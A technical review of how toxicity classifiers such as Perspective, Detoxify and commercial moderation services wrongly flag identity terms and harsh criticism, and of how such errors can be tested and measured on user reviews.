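Welbl and colleagues also measured how often identity terms appeared in flagged text that didn't come from online comments. They had a language model continue sentence openings from web pages and scored the results with Perspective. "Gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the generated texts but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5, so Perspective was about six times as likely to flag a text containing the word as an average text.

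One of the researchers inspected 50 of those flagged texts, chosen at random, and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Like the chess figure, the 32% is a share of flagged texts. Depending on the unclear cases, between about a third and two-thirds of the flags were wrong. That range is rough because one person checked only 50 texts.

The researchers then trained another model only on web pages that Perspective had scored at or below 0.05. Perspective flagged far fewer of this model's texts, but 30.2% of those it did flag contained "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring texts from the heavily filtered models to be non-toxic. With most of the openly abusive text gone, false alarms made up a larger share of the texts that still scored high.

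Moderation has also removed much of the worst abuse from published reviews, so false alarms on identity terms may make up a larger share of the flags there than among newly submitted reviews. This is an inference from machine-written text, and nobody has tested it on reviews.

### Commercial services since 2024

Commercial moderation services make these errors too, not just old research models. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. The table gives each service's false positive rate on Civil Comments and the share of hateful texts it missed in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of mostly subtle hate speech. The researchers also read 928 false alarms from ToxiGen and from HateXplain, a dataset of short texts. The last column gives the share in which a neutral sentence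 seemed to trigger the service only because it named a group.

| Service | False positive rate, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen | False alarms from neutral mentions of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3% | 75% | 6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 52% | 20% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 33% | 15% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 64% | 27% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 36% | 18% |

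Perspective scores best in two of the columns, but Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so that test was close to its source domain. On HateXplain, Perspective's false positive rate was 42%. The services also wrongly flagged factual descriptions of groups and replies that challenged hate speech, so they may wrongly flag reviews that report discrimination. Google's service did worst on some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185.

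To isolate the effect of single words, Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that named a minority and swapped in the corresponding majority group. They used 25,738 pairs based on the templates by Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. "Gay" had one of the strongest effects, raising the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. Changes were generally larger in harmless sentences, because hateful sentences already score high and have less room to rise.

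Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's tool for moderating live chat. Even at its strictest setting, it caught only 22% of hateful messages. The researchers then picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting, although Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of sensitive words. That rate applies to a small set of phrases chosen to be difficult. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked about 9% of the non-hateful posts in the dataset the phrases came from.

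Newer language models still have trouble with words whose meaning depends on the speaker. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose models and models built for moderation on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use for themselves. Every model's judgements agreed poorly with those of the human annotators, who also found the task difficult. Giving the models definitions improved some decisions and made others worse.

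None of these audits included reviews. They show that commercial services can react to identity terms much as the early Wikipedia classifiers did, but the services' error rates could be quite different on reviews of hotels or employers.

### When the group's name matters

The simplest remedy is to make the classifier ignore identity terms. Garg and colleagues tested a version of this, which they call blindness. But a classifier that ignores these terms can miss hostile reviews, such as the earlier example "Too many Muslims work here".

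Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to methods that reduce the weight of identity terms, and propose giving the classifier more information instead. They used a program to score how subjective a text is, from 0 for factual statements to 1 for personal opinion. In four datasets of posts and comments, BERT's false alarms on texts with identity terms tended to be less subjective than the toxic texts it caught. Adding the subjectivity score and a signal for identity terms raised F1 by up to 2.43%. The method would probably help less with reviews, because most reviews are opinions, including friendly ones that mention identity, such as "We're a gay couple and we adored this hotel."

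Hateful reviews can also attack a group without naming it, like the one about the restaurant cooking a dog. Hartmann and colleagues read 1,086 hateful texts that the commercial services had missed. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of them expressed hate only by implication, and another 8% to 15% referred to the group by an unusual name or a paraphrase. So a classifier that relies on familiar identity terms can miss these attacks while flagging harmless reviews that use those terms.

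How much weight a classifier should give identity terms depends partly on how often people use them to attack others, which nobody has measured in reviews. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reviews that mention a group are attacks. A classifier that flags 20% of the harmless ones raises 198 false alarms. If ignoring the term cut that rate to 1%, there would be about 10 false alarms, but the classifier might miss, say, five more attacks. A site that automatically deletes flagged reviews would have good reason to ignore the term, while one whose moderators read every flag might prefer to check the extra 188 reviews to catch those attacks.

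## Do classifiers mistake harsh criticism for abuse?

Toxicity classifiers sometimes flag harsh criticism as abuse. Tests on other kinds of text suggest that rude words cause these errors more than negative opinions do. A review that calmly explains why a product is worthless will probably get a low toxicity score, while one that calls the product stupid may get a very high one. No published test has confirmed this on human-labeled reviews.

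### The target of an insult

A review site would normally publish "This kettle is useless" and "This company is useless". It might hesitate to publish "Sarah, the branch manager, is useless", and it would remove the same remark about a nationality. Because all four remarks use the same word, a moderator has to look at who or what it describes.

Online comments are poor training data for distinguishing harsh criticism from abuse. People who write "stupid" or "moron" in an online argument are usually insulting someone, so a classifier can predict the label from the word alone, without identifying what it describes. The labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" don't specify the target either.

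OLID, one of the tweet datasets in the transfer experiments, does label targets. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) reports that 2,507 of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets (54%) attack an individual, 1,152 (25%) attack a group, and 551 (12%) contain swearing with no target. The other 430 (9%) target something else, such as an organisation, event or issue (*SemEval-2020 Task 12*, 2020). Contempt for companies is therefore rare in this data, but it counts as offensive, so a classifier trained only to separate offensive tweets from the rest learns to flag it along with personal insults.

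Identifying the target is difficult even for classifiers trained to do it. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, fine-tuned BERT models on OLID. The models' macro F1 was 0.795 for detecting offensive tweets but 0.557 for deciding whether a targeted insult was about an individual, a group or something else. Always choosing the most common target would have scored 0.21.

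People also find criticism of a named person hard to judge. For *DoDo Learning* (Williams, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), annotators labelled 28,000 tweets to British MPs and footballers as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. A critical tweet had to give a reason based on the person's actions, not their identity. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.67 among a trained team for tweets to MPs and 0.50 among crowdworkers for tweets to footballers. In a random sample of tweets to MPs, critical tweets outnumbered abusive ones by nearly four to one. In that sample, a classifier that flagged a third of the critical tweets would raise more false alarms than correct flags, even if it caught all the abuse.

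The labelling instructions in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* (2024) class an example tweet as critical, even though it calls someone an idiot, because its main tone is critical. An invented review such as "The manager is an idiot who charged us twice and refused a refund" might also count as critical under that rule, but the people who labelled the Wikipedia comments would probably have called it toxic.

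### Lower ratings and higher toxicity scores

In *Effect of Toxic Review Content on Overall Product Sentiment*, Mukhopadhyay and Sahney compared toxicity scores with star ratings for 21,600 Google Play reviews, 1,200 for each of 18 apps. They chose the reviews by rating, so that a third had three stars and a sixth had each of the other ratings. They scored the text with Perspective and with a separate program that measures how positive or negative the wording is.

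Each additional star was associated with a toxicity score 0.034 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sentiment score 0.159 higher. This linear estimate implies that one-star reviews score 0.136 higher for toxicity than five-star reviews.

Unhappy customers may write more rudely, Perspective may treat negative opinions as toxic, or both. If *bₜ* is the change in actual toxicity per star and *bₑ* is the change in Perspective's error per star, then

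*bₜ* + *bₑ* = −0.034.

The difference could come from ruder writing (*bₜ*), from the classifier (*bₑ*), or from both. Separating the two requires human labels, which the study did not have. Mukhopadhyay and Sahney acknowledge that they could not have detected a bias in the scoring tools. They conclude that toxicity lowers "overall product sentiment", but they built that measure partly from the toxicity scores, so the conclusion does not help separate the two explanations.

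The average difference is also a poor guide to how many reviews a site would flag. If every one-star review scored 0.136 higher than a similar five-star review, few might cross a threshold of 0.5. But the average difference would be about the same if one in six one-star reviews scored 0.9 instead of 0.1 and the rest scored no higher. The study does not report flag rates. The NLPGuard study does, and Detoxify flagged cons more often than pros, but that result is ambiguous in the same way.

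### Rude words or negative opinions?

Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, which introduces Detoxify, gives the example "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which gets a toxicity score of 99.70%, or 0.05% without the word "stupid". Both versions are complaints and neither insults another person, so the high score seems to come from the word rather than the negative feeling. Unitary chose this sentence to illustrate a weakness, and one example can't show how often the problem occurs, but a similar sentence, such as "I am tired of replacing this stupid charger", would be unremarkable in a product review.

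A larger test used peer reviews of scientific papers, which are often very negative but seldom contain rude words. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran Perspective on 313 sentences from such reviews. The average score was 0.03 and the highest was 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged none of them, not even "I find this assumption absurd."

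The researchers see this as a failure, because they had labelled 131 of the sentences toxic under a broad definition that includes unhelpful criticism. For a site that wants to publish harsh reviews, the result is fairly encouraging, because Perspective evidently did not treat negative opinions as toxic when academics expressed them in formal language. Angry customers are likely to write less formally, so the result may not apply to their reviews.

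The language model GPT-4 made the opposite mistake when Luo and colleagues asked it, without further guidance, whether each sentence was toxic. It flagged nearly all of them, including, the published scores imply, 165 of the 182 that people had judged acceptable. After the researchers gave it detailed definitions, it flagged 38 of those 182 and caught 101 of the 131 toxic sentences.

The difficulty has persisted since GPT-4. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to detect toxic posts in online communities that discuss AI, and found that the model mainly had trouble distinguishing strong criticism from toxicity. In a general sample, the model flagged 3.1% of posts while people marked 1.8% as toxic, so at most 58% of its flags were correct.

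Some words are common in both complaints and insults. *ToxCCIn* (2021) identifies negative adjectives such as "disgusting", "lazy" and "incompetent" as a major source of a toxicity classifier's false positives. A customer could call a meal "disgusting", and an employee could call a management team "incompetent".

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, tested three classifiers, trained on Jigsaw data, Civil Comments and tweets, on sentences that all contained a word like "disgusting". Of these, 140 were hateful, such as a statement that a group is disgusting, and 140 objected to such statements, such as "You have to stop calling" the group disgusting. Over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers flagged most of the hateful sentences and most of the objections.

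The researchers calculated each classifier's average error rate across all thresholds from 0 to 1. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence a score of 1 and every other sentence a score of 0 would have an average error rate of 0. One that flagged everything at every threshold would have a rate of 0.5, because half of the sentences are hateful. The rate was 0.40 for the Jigsaw classifier, 0.41 for the Civil Comments classifier and 0.50 for the tweet classifier.

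These classifiers were poor at distinguishing abuse from objections to abuse, which matters for employees who report what a manager said. But every sentence names a protected group, so identity terms may have raised the scores as well. The result doesn't show how the classifiers would score "disgusting" in a food review.

### Harsh words about objects

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, varies the target instead. "All cocktails like these are vile" has the same form as a test sentence that calls members of a protected group vile. The table shows how often Perspective and two BERT models trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets flagged harsh sentences about different targets.

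| Target | Number of sentences | Perspective | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 65 | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Individuals | 65 | 15% | 72% | 45% |
| Other groups, such as artists | 62 | 37% | 65% | 40% |
| Protected groups | 140 | 96% | 89% | 84% |

All three detectors distinguished objects from protected groups fairly well, so they did not react to harsh words alone. Perspective wrongly flagged 3 of the 65 sentences about objects, which could almost be product reviews, and the BERT models wrongly flagged 8 and 10. The BERT models made more mistakes on sentences about individuals, often classifying contempt for one person as hatred of a group.

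Röttger and colleagues tested for hate speech using Perspective's score for attacks on identity, not its toxicity score. A toxicity classifier should flag some of their sentences about individuals, such as "I will hurt you", so those flags are errors only for a hate speech detector. Toxicity classifiers may also wrongly flag insults aimed at objects more often than these detectors do, because they are trained to flag insults of every kind.

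Some researchers have deliberately used negative sentiment as a sign of toxicity. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2018), in *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments*, reasoned that users can disguise a swear word more easily than they can hide their feelings. Adding sentiment scores helped their detector when users tried to evade it. On a review site, the same feature might raise the toxicity score of every dissatisfied customer's review.

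A study could compare how a toxicity classifier scores abusive and non-abusive reviews that express similar sentiment. In *Abusive text transformation using LLMs* (2025), language models rewrote abusive tweets and reviews to remove the abuse while keeping the sentiment similar. That study evaluated the language models, but running a toxicity classifier on each original and its rewrite would show how much of the score depends on abuse.

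These results make it unlikely that Perspective gives app reviews lower toxicity scores just because the users are happy. A more likely explanation for the Google Play result is that one-star reviews contain more rude words. But this doesn't show whether the scores are right, because the same rude word can be aimed at a product or at people, as in "stupid app" and "stupid developers".

### Reviews that call a workplace "toxic"

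Employees often use "toxic" to describe a bad workplace, as in the complaint about a toxic environment that Šćepanović and colleagues quote. Nobody seems to have tested how toxicity classifiers react to the word. People call each other toxic in online arguments, so a classifier might well have learned to treat the word as an insult. It could also have learned to associate the word with calm discussions of behaviour or chemicals.

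Whether a harsh review counts as abuse can also depend on its target. "The culture is toxic" criticises a company, but some raters would call "My manager is toxic" an insult because it judges a person. Both statements can help someone decide whether to work there. If a classifier flagged such reviews and the site removed them, job seekers would lose warnings about the worst employers.

Counting how many of the cons in the NLPGuard study contain the word "toxic" would give a partial answer without any human labels. Detoxify flagged 6,495 of the cons. If more than 6,495 contain the word, Detoxify must have left some of those unflagged. If fewer do, the share of them that Detoxify flagged would still show whether the word tends to occur with a flag, though not whether it caused the flag.

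### The same review under different rules

Whether a flag on a harsh review is an error depends on the site's rules. Nayak and Garera (2022), in *Deploying Unified BERT Moderation Model for E-Commerce Reviews*, list the reasons Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, rejects reviews. They give "Product is bull sh*t" as an example of profane or abusive content and "Ok product but top coat was bad" as an acceptable review. In 2024, Yelp's *Content Guidelines* allowed colourful language, so flagging the first sentence there would probably have been a false positive.

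Other companies categorise unacceptable content differently. DoorDash's *Content Guidelines* for its delivery service prohibit dehumanising, discriminatory, threatening and harassing content, and separately prohibit sexually explicit content regardless of intent. Google's policy glossary for user contributions lists "Obscenity or profanity", "Harassment" and "Hate speech" as separate terms.

A site can also prohibit a review because of its subject, even if the language is acceptable. Yelp told users not to review their own employer and said reviews were not the place for rants about a business's employment practices. A polite account of a toxic workplace could therefore break Yelp's rules, even though it would belong on an employer-review site.

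These differences can greatly affect measured precision. In a made-up example, a classifier flags 1,000 reviews, of which 600 contain swearing about a product, 300 harass a staff member and 100 attack a protected group. If a site bans all swearing, every flag is correct and precision is 100%. If it allows swearing about products, precision is 40%.

The number of reviews a platform removes depends on its rules. Fortune (2023) reports that Yelp removed 26,500 reviews in 2022 for breaking its rules on hate speech, threats or lewdness. That count excludes reviews with rude language that Yelp allows.

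Detoxify gives separate scores for obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity, which could help a site apply its own rules. Yelp, for example, could ignore the obscenity score and act on the threat score. But none of the scores is designed to distinguish contempt for a product from contempt for the manager who sold it.

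## Which controlled tests expose reliance on particular words?

Rude words, identity terms and hostile opinions often occur in the same review, so the score of an ordinary review does not show which of them a toxicity classifier reacted to. Controlled tests separate them by changing one word in a text, or using short texts written to differ in a single respect, and comparing the scores. These tests give better evidence of a cause than the word-importance audit of company reviews, which did not test the effect of removing a word. Researchers have run controlled tests on online comments and invented sentences, but apparently not on reviews.

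### Swapping one word in real text

In a word substitution test, the tester replaces one word in a real text and records the change in score. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, did this with the names of controversial public figures. They took 1,000 short comments from each of four sources, including Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy, and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each comment with each name in turn. Mentioning a particular singer or politician isn't rude in itself, so the scores should hardly change.

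The classifier's sensitivity to a name *n* is the average of *f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*) over all the comments, where *f*(*x*) is a comment's toxicity score and *f*(*xₙ*) is its score with that name. On Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The gap between a single comment's highest and lowest scores across all the names averaged 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the source. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

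Changes of this size matter when a score is close to the threshold. The researchers compared the set of comments flagged with the original pronoun, *A*, with the set flagged after the swap, *B*, using

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If the classifier flags 100 comments before a name swap and 100 after it, with 80 in both sets, then 120 different comments were flagged in total and the result is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33. The average over all names ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Swapping names also tended to change low scores more than high ones, so mild reviews could be more sensitive to a swap than abusive ones.

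Word-swap tests suit reviews because they require no toxicity labels and work on text from the target domain. A tester could put different company names into the same employee review, or change "black" to "brown" in furniture reviews. But the swap must not change the correct label. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should not get the same score. Real text may also offer few harmless sentences. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing neutral terms for minorities were labelled as hate speech.

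A swap test can also miss a clear effect that appears only in sentences similar to the chosen ones. *Double Perturbation* (2021) addresses this by changing up to three other words in a sentence before making the swap. This revealed noticeable bias in a text classifier on test sentences selected because simple swaps showed almost none. For the pair "actor" and "actress", the direction of the bias reversed.

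### Short tests of one ability each

A functional test asks whether a classifier can do one specific thing, such as recognise that a sentence merely mentions a group. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests for HateCheck by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 use hateful sentences and 11 use harmless sentences that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, differs from a hateful test sentence by one word. Five people checked the label of each sentence, and the researchers removed sentences with doubtful labels, which left 3,728.

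The table shows how often four detectors wrongly flagged some of the harmless sentences. SiftNinja is a commercial service from Two Hat. The Perspective figures again use its identity-attack score.

| Harmless sentences | Number | Perspective | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 126 | 16% | 79% | 41% | 0% |
| Positive mention of a group | 189 | 46% | 78% | 47% | 0% |
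| A slur's innocent meaning | 30 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 67% |
| Swearing at nobody | 100 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 96% | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 173 | 84% | 73% | 67% | 20% |

All four detectors handled swearing aimed at nobody, so swear words alone did not trigger them. Perspective and the BERT models did badly on negation and quoted hate. SiftNinja seems to have done best, but it made few false alarms because it flagged very little, catching only 9% of the hateful sentences. A test suite therefore also needs abusive sentences.

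Functional tests can find errors that affect every group equally, which swapping one group's name for another would miss. In HateCheck, Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups on sentences that differed only in the group named. Swapping the names would probably have revealed little, even though Perspective flagged nearly half of the friendly sentences.

Functional tests find only the failures their designers thought of. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it is good in general. Their tests also exclude cases people disagree about, such as jokes, and anything that requires more context than a single short text.

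### HateCheck since 2021

By 2025 the best commercial service made almost no mistakes on HateCheck. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, compared several services with a product of their own company, Contextual AI. When they used only OpenAI's hate scores, its service wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless sentences (2%) and missed none of the hateful ones. It flagged 413 of the harmless sentences (35%) when they used all of its harm categories.

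Perspective had changed too, and now flagged a smaller share of both harmless and hateful sentences. In December 2020, its identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, had flagged 52% of the harmless sentences and missed 10.5% of the hateful ones. In spring 2025, the same score and threshold flagged 21% and missed 19%.

HateCheck's sentences have been publicly available for years, so developers could have trained on them, and a near-perfect result may not carry over to other text. To see how far the results depended on the original groups, Willats and colleagues filled the same templates with Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people. F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.923 for OpenAI's hate scores, from 0.887 to 0.420 for Meta's LlamaGuard and from 0.851 to 0.143 for Perspective's identity-attack score. Part of this drop occurred because many hate speech policies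 do not protect these groups. When the researchers also used Perspective's other scores, its F1 was 0.771. Filling the templates with "cashiers" or "landlords" to imitate reviews would create a similar problem.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, but leaves out HateCheck's tests of reclaimed slurs and of innocent meanings of slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*. Of the general-purpose language models they tested, OpenAI's o3 had the best F1 scores, between 0.80 and 0.89 in these four languages. Across the models, the hardest sentences were those that quoted or mentioned hate to condemn it, and negated hate was also difficult. The BERT models and Perspective had struggled with the same kinds of sentence in English. Models released since o3 may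 do better.

### Testing a concept instead of a word

A classifier may react to a whole family of words, such as words for disgust, rather than to any one of them. Nejadgholi and colleagues ask whether the concept behind such a family is enough to trigger the label "abusive", whatever the rest of the sentence means. Identity terms may have contributed to the average error rates of 0.40 to 0.50 on their sentences about protected groups.

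The researchers therefore wrote another set of sentences about groups such as doctors, teachers and football players. For disgust, the abusive sentences included "[group] are known for being trash" and the acceptable ones included "It's reasonable that [group] are feeling vindictive." The average error rate across all thresholds was 0.08 for the classifier trained on Jigsaw data, 0.13 for the one trained on Civil Comments and 0.36 for the one trained on tweets. The lower rates suggest that identity terms caused much of the first two classifiers' earlier errors, though the two sets of sentences also differ in other ways. For words of anger, the rates were still 0.28, 0.35 and 0.36.

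Writing such sets by hand takes time, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried a method that requires only examples of the concept:

1. Fill a template such as "[group] are [emotion word]" with several hundred words for anger and disgust, and collect random tweets for comparison.
2. Record the list of numbers with which the classifier represents each text internally.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The direction at right angles to its boundary, *v*, represents the concept.
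4. Take 2,000 ordinary tweets and calculate how much the abuse score of each would rise if its representation moved slightly in that direction.

If *r*(*x*) is the representation of a tweet and *h* turns a representation into a score, the last step calculates

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*r*(*x*)) · *v*.

The share of tweets with a positive *S* shows whether the classifier associates the concept with abuse, and the sum of the positive values divided by the number of tweets shows how strongly. The share was 100% for both the Jigsaw classifier and the tweet classifier. The strength was 0.04 for the Jigsaw classifier, no more than for a random set of tweets (0.05), but 0.15 for the tweet classifier, compared with 0.01 for a random set. Both had learned the association, but only the tweet classifier relied on it heavily enough to override the context, which matches its poor results on the handwritten sentences.

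A developer could apply this test to reviews by filling in the template "The [product] is [negative adjective]" and using random reviews for comparison. This would work with Detoxify but not with Perspective, because the test requires access to the classifier's internal numbers. The results are useful only for comparing classifiers. They don't give an error rate, and a low value doesn't prove that a classifier is sound.

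### Comparing scores between groups of texts

Borkan and colleagues devised three versions of AUC that show where an identity term disrupts the order of the scores. They divide the test texts into a subgroup, which mentions a particular identity, and a background, which contains the rest. In a made-up example, a classifier gives 12 reviews these scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |
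| Subgroup (mentions "gay") | 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 |

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic texts within the subgroup. Every toxic review here scores higher than every non-toxic one, so all nine pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1.0.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic texts from the background with non-toxic texts from the subgroup. The toxic score of 0.55 is lower than 0.60 and 0.75, and 0.70 is lower than 0.75. Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. A low value warns of false positives in the subgroup.
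- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic texts from the background with toxic texts from the subgroup. All nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1.0. A low value would warn of missed abuse in the subgroup.

The ordinary AUC for all 12 reviews is fairly high, at 33/36 or 0.92, but a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three harmless reviews that mention "gay" and none of the other harmless reviews.

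Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text containing identity terms. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC improved greatly for the worst terms:

| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
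| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More than half the time, the first version of Perspective scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without the word. Subgroup AUC for the term was already 0.98, so Perspective could distinguish toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word, but it scored all of them too high.

Another measure of this shift is one half minus the probability that a harmless background text scores higher than a harmless subgroup text. It is 0 when the two sets score alike and 0.5 when the subgroup always scores higher. For "homosexual", it fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the sixth version. A harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 95% of the time, although the toxic sentences now mostly scored higher than either.

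The researchers repeated the comparison on real comments in which crowdworkers had marked the identities mentioned. This let them include phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. Most groups' results improved on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated the extra text, but changed much less on comments of all lengths. Results for "black" and "asian", for which Jigsaw had added no text, did not improve.

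### Why a good AUC can hide a bad threshold

All versions of AUC depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives toxic comments scores from 0.6 to 0.9 and non-toxic ones scores from 0.1 to 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the unfamiliar wording of reviews halves every score, toxic reviews score from 0.30 to 0.45 and non-toxic ones from 0.05 to 0.20. AUC is 1.0 in both domains, but the 0.5 threshold flags no toxic reviews. If every score *s* instead rises to (1 + *s*)/2, AUC is still 1.0, but the threshold flags every review.

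Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit. Perspective had an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments but missed 21% of the toxic comments. On ToxiGen its AUC was 0.83, meaning it ranked a hateful text above a harmless one about five times in six, but it missed 75% of the hateful texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts. AUC tended to be higher than accuracy across the services they audited, and they suspect that poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors.

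A tester can detect such a shift with the Borkan measures by treating reviews as the subgroup and comments as the background. In the halving example, some toxic reviews score lower than some non-toxic comments, so the BNSP AUC falls below 1.0. This calculation requires human labels for the reviews.

### A small test suite for reviews

The suite below illustrates how to apply these designs to reviews. Its sentences are invented, and the table contains no results.

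| Ability | Sentence | Expected label | What a wrong label would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sense | "The black desk looks good against a white wall." | Non-toxic | The classifier treats colours as races |
| Self-description | "I'm a gay man and the hotel staff made me feel welcome." | Non-toxic | It treats naming an identity as an attack |
| Report of discrimination | "My manager said he would never promote a Muslim." | Non-toxic | It confuses reporting prejudice with expressing it |
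| Harsh product criticism | "This blender is garbage and belongs in the bin." | Non-toxic | It ignores what the insult is aimed at |
| Abuse of staff | "The receptionist is garbage and belongs in the bin." | Toxic | It misses contempt for a person that contains no swearing |

The last two sentences differ only in their target, so a classifier that gives them the same label must get one of them wrong. Each of the first three also needs a version with only the suspect words changed before a tester can attribute its score to those words. If the desk sentence scores high, the tester can change "black" to "brown" and "white" to "cream". If the score stays high, the colours were not the cause. In the hotel sentence, "gay" could become "tall", and in the report of discrimination, "Muslim" could become "graduate".

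A usable suite would contain dozens of sentences for each ability it tests, with varied products, jobs and wording, because a classifier can get a single sentence right or wrong by chance. Several people should also check the labels against the site's rules, as annotators checked HateCheck's labels against a definition of hate speech.

### Are templates too unlike real reviews?

Real reviews are longer than template sentences, cover several subjects, and contain spelling mistakes and sarcasm. A classifier might fail on a template containing the word "black" but do well when the word appears in a paragraph about furniture, or it might pass the template test and fail on a real review.

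Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, tested how much wording affects a classifier's scores. They used GPT-3.5 to write new sentences for 24 of HateCheck's test categories, and a second language model to filter out those that did not fit. By automatic measures, the new sentences were more varied and natural than HateCheck's templates. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, gave harmless sentences an average hate score of 0.63 on the templates and 0.36 on the new sentences. For hateful sentences, the averages were 0.91 and 0.77. The templates therefore made HateBERT look more prone to false alarms, and better at catching hate, than the new sentences did. If the same held for reviews, a template suite would exaggerate false positives and understate missed abuse.

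More natural wording makes it harder to know what a test is testing, so when a classifier fails, the test sentence may be at fault. An expert judged that 11% of the filtered sentences about trans people or about no protected group did not fit the ability they were meant to test. One sentence labeled "non-hateful" called for the eradication of all heterosexuals. Ng and colleagues also found that only 47% to 70% of sentences written by a language model matched the intended test, depending on the language.

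Templates seem to identify the right words. Borkan and colleagues found that the terms with the worst results in template sentences belonged to the groups with the worst results in real comments. Templates are less reliable for estimating the size of the effect. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms in both templates and real posts, the size of the effect varied more in the real posts.

Template sentences can help find the cause of a classifier's errors, even though they don't measure how often it errs on real reviews. A tester who finds that "black" raises the score of a template sentence about a desk can collect a few hundred real furniture reviews that contain the word, change it to "brown" and score both versions. If the scores hardly change, the surrounding text probably gives the classifier enough context, and the template failure matters little for furniture reviews of that kind.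 If many reviews drop below the threshold after the change, the word is causing flags in real reviews, and people need to read only those reviews to count the wrong flags.

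## How can error rates be measured on real reviews?

To measure a toxicity classifier's errors, people have to label a sample of reviews, including some that the classifier did not flag. The flag rate is not a substitute, because very different error rates can produce the same number of flags. A few hundred labels give a good estimate of precision, but estimating recall can take thousands.

### What a flag rate leaves open

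Some flags fall on toxic reviews and the rest on harmless ones. If *p* is prevalence, *r* recall and *f* the false positive rate,

flag rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In the NLPGuard study, Detoxify flagged 1.645% of the company reviews. That gives one equation with three unknowns, and many combinations satisfy it:

| Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
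|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | 1.49% | 703 | 6,521 | 10% |
| 1.8% | 80% | 0.21% | 6,324 | 900 | 88% |
| 1.8% | 20% | 1.31% | 1,581 | 5,643 | 22% |

In the first row, correct flags make up 0.2% × 80% = 0.16% of all reviews. Since 1.645% of all reviews are flagged, the other 1.485% must be wrong flags. Dividing that by the 99.8% of reviews that are harmless gives a false positive rate of 1.49%. Precision is 0.16/1.645, or about 10%.

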